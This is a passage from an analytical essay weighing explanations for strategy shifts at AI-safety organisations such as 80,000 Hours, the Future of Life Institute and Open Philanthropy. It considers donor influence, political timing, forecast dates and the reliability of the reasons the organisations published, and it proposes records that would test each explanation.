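80,000 Hours said in its announcement that it might reconsider its strategy if, for example, it received new information about AI's likely trajectory. It then moved its own forecast dates for AGI later but kept the strategy. As in the invented calculation, this makes it somewhat less likely that the expectation of AGI by 2030 was decisive. A delay of a few years would not undermine the belief that AI was the most important problem, and that belief explains the focus on AI better than any forecast date does. It is still unclear whether nearer forecast dates or a new chief executive determined when the change came.

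### The Future of Life Institute's campaign

The Future of Life Institute isn't subject to the usual pressure from donors because it is funded by an endowment. Vitalik Buterin, who had supplied the money, criticized its political advocacy in March 2026, but the institute continued that work. The independent Lebanese groups mostly left their donors when the donors' interests changed, even though they then had to find money elsewhere. The institute already has its money, so it should find it even easier to ignore a donor.

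This independence rules out only one kind of self-interest. The leaders could still follow their own political preferences or campaign to stay prominent in a debate that many new groups had joined, and no outside funder could stop them.

Politics explains the timing of the $8 million advertising campaign better than money does. The campaign began in 2026, a congressional election year, and the institute cited majorities in favor of regulation in the states where it advertised. The endowment made the campaign affordable, but it cannot explain the timing because the institute had had it since 2021.

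Jenkins and colleagues limit their conclusions about political openings to moderate groups that want access to the political system. Advertisements for "commonsense" safety rules fit that description better than a demand to prohibit superintelligence does. The veto of California's SB 1047 may also have pushed the institute to appeal directly to the public, just as hostile policy helped the antinuclear activists. Political success and defeat could both have encouraged the campaign, so politics explains its methods better than its goal.

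The goal came from an argument about control that Aguirre published seven months before the October 2025 statement and eleven months before the advertisements. The timing fits a change in belief, but the worry was not new, since the pause letter had already warned about losing control of AI. The clearest change was in the institute's trust in companies, because it asked the labs to act first in 2023 and no longer did in 2025.

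MIRI, which had its own reserves, had already called in January 2024 for governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. This makes it less likely that one donor or one organization's finances explain the demand. But the two organizations' leaders knew each other's arguments, so their judgments about AI were not independent.

### Reasons written for an audience

In all four cases, most of the evidence comes from what the organizations published, and they had reasons to present their decisions favorably. Open Philanthropy wrote for applicants and critics, 80,000 Hours for people who might change careers, and the Future of Life Institute for voters and politicians. A new insight about AI sounds like a better reason for a change than a lost donor or a funder's preference, so an organization may emphasize the insight even when it mattered less.

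The objection is weaker when the published reason is unflattering. Open Philanthropy gained little by revealing that it had expected FTX to give tens of billions of dollars. In 2024 Good Ventures attributed its withdrawal from several areas to its own limits and preferences. These organizations sometimes name money and donors as causes, even when another explanation would look better.

80,000 Hours did not mention its funder in the announcement. It would probably have left the funder out whether or not the funder had influenced the change, so the omission is little evidence either way.

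Explanations can also change after a decision, as Open Philanthropy's did after it raised its bar for catastrophic-risk grants. Karnofsky's reasons from January 2023 deserve more weight than the one Berger added over a year later, because Karnofsky set the bar and gave his reasons soon afterward.

Private records from before each decision would be better evidence, particularly if people had to act on what they said.

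| Decision | Most useful records | Evidence for a changed belief |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 plan to double spending | The staff's recommendation to Tuna and Moskovitz, with any estimate of the right budget if FTX had survived | The staff would have wanted a similar increase with FTX still giving |
| 2025 growth | Budget limits and ratings of technical proposals for 2024 and 2025 | Staff rated similar proposals higher in 2025, and had left money unspent in 2024 |
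| Focus on AGI | Dated probabilities from individual staff, and correspondence with Open Philanthropy about grants | Staff supported the change after their own dates moved nearer, without a request from the funder |
| Campaign against superintelligence | Board minutes, budgets and early polling from 2024 and 2025 | Leaders chose a prohibition before they knew it was popular |

Even these records would not show whether staff reached their funder's view independently or persuaded themselves that it was correct, because both groups would write the same private memos. Comparing colleagues could help. If the people at 80,000 Hours whose dates moved most were also the ones who changed their minds about its focus, the dates probably mattered. If everyone's view changed after Bowerman took over, regardless of their dates, the change in leadership would be the better explanation.

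New donors could also provide a test of Open Philanthropy's reasoning. The formula F = k/v − G implies that it should spend more when other funders leave and less when they arrive. If Anthropic's staff give heavily to AI safety after they can sell their shares in 2027, Coefficient Giving should reduce its own AI grants, other things being equal. It might still increase them if it had become richer, which would lower v. If its wealth stayed about the same and it kept increasing its AI grants after the new money arrived, a funding gap could no longer explain the increases, and a higher estimate of k would become a much more likely explanation.
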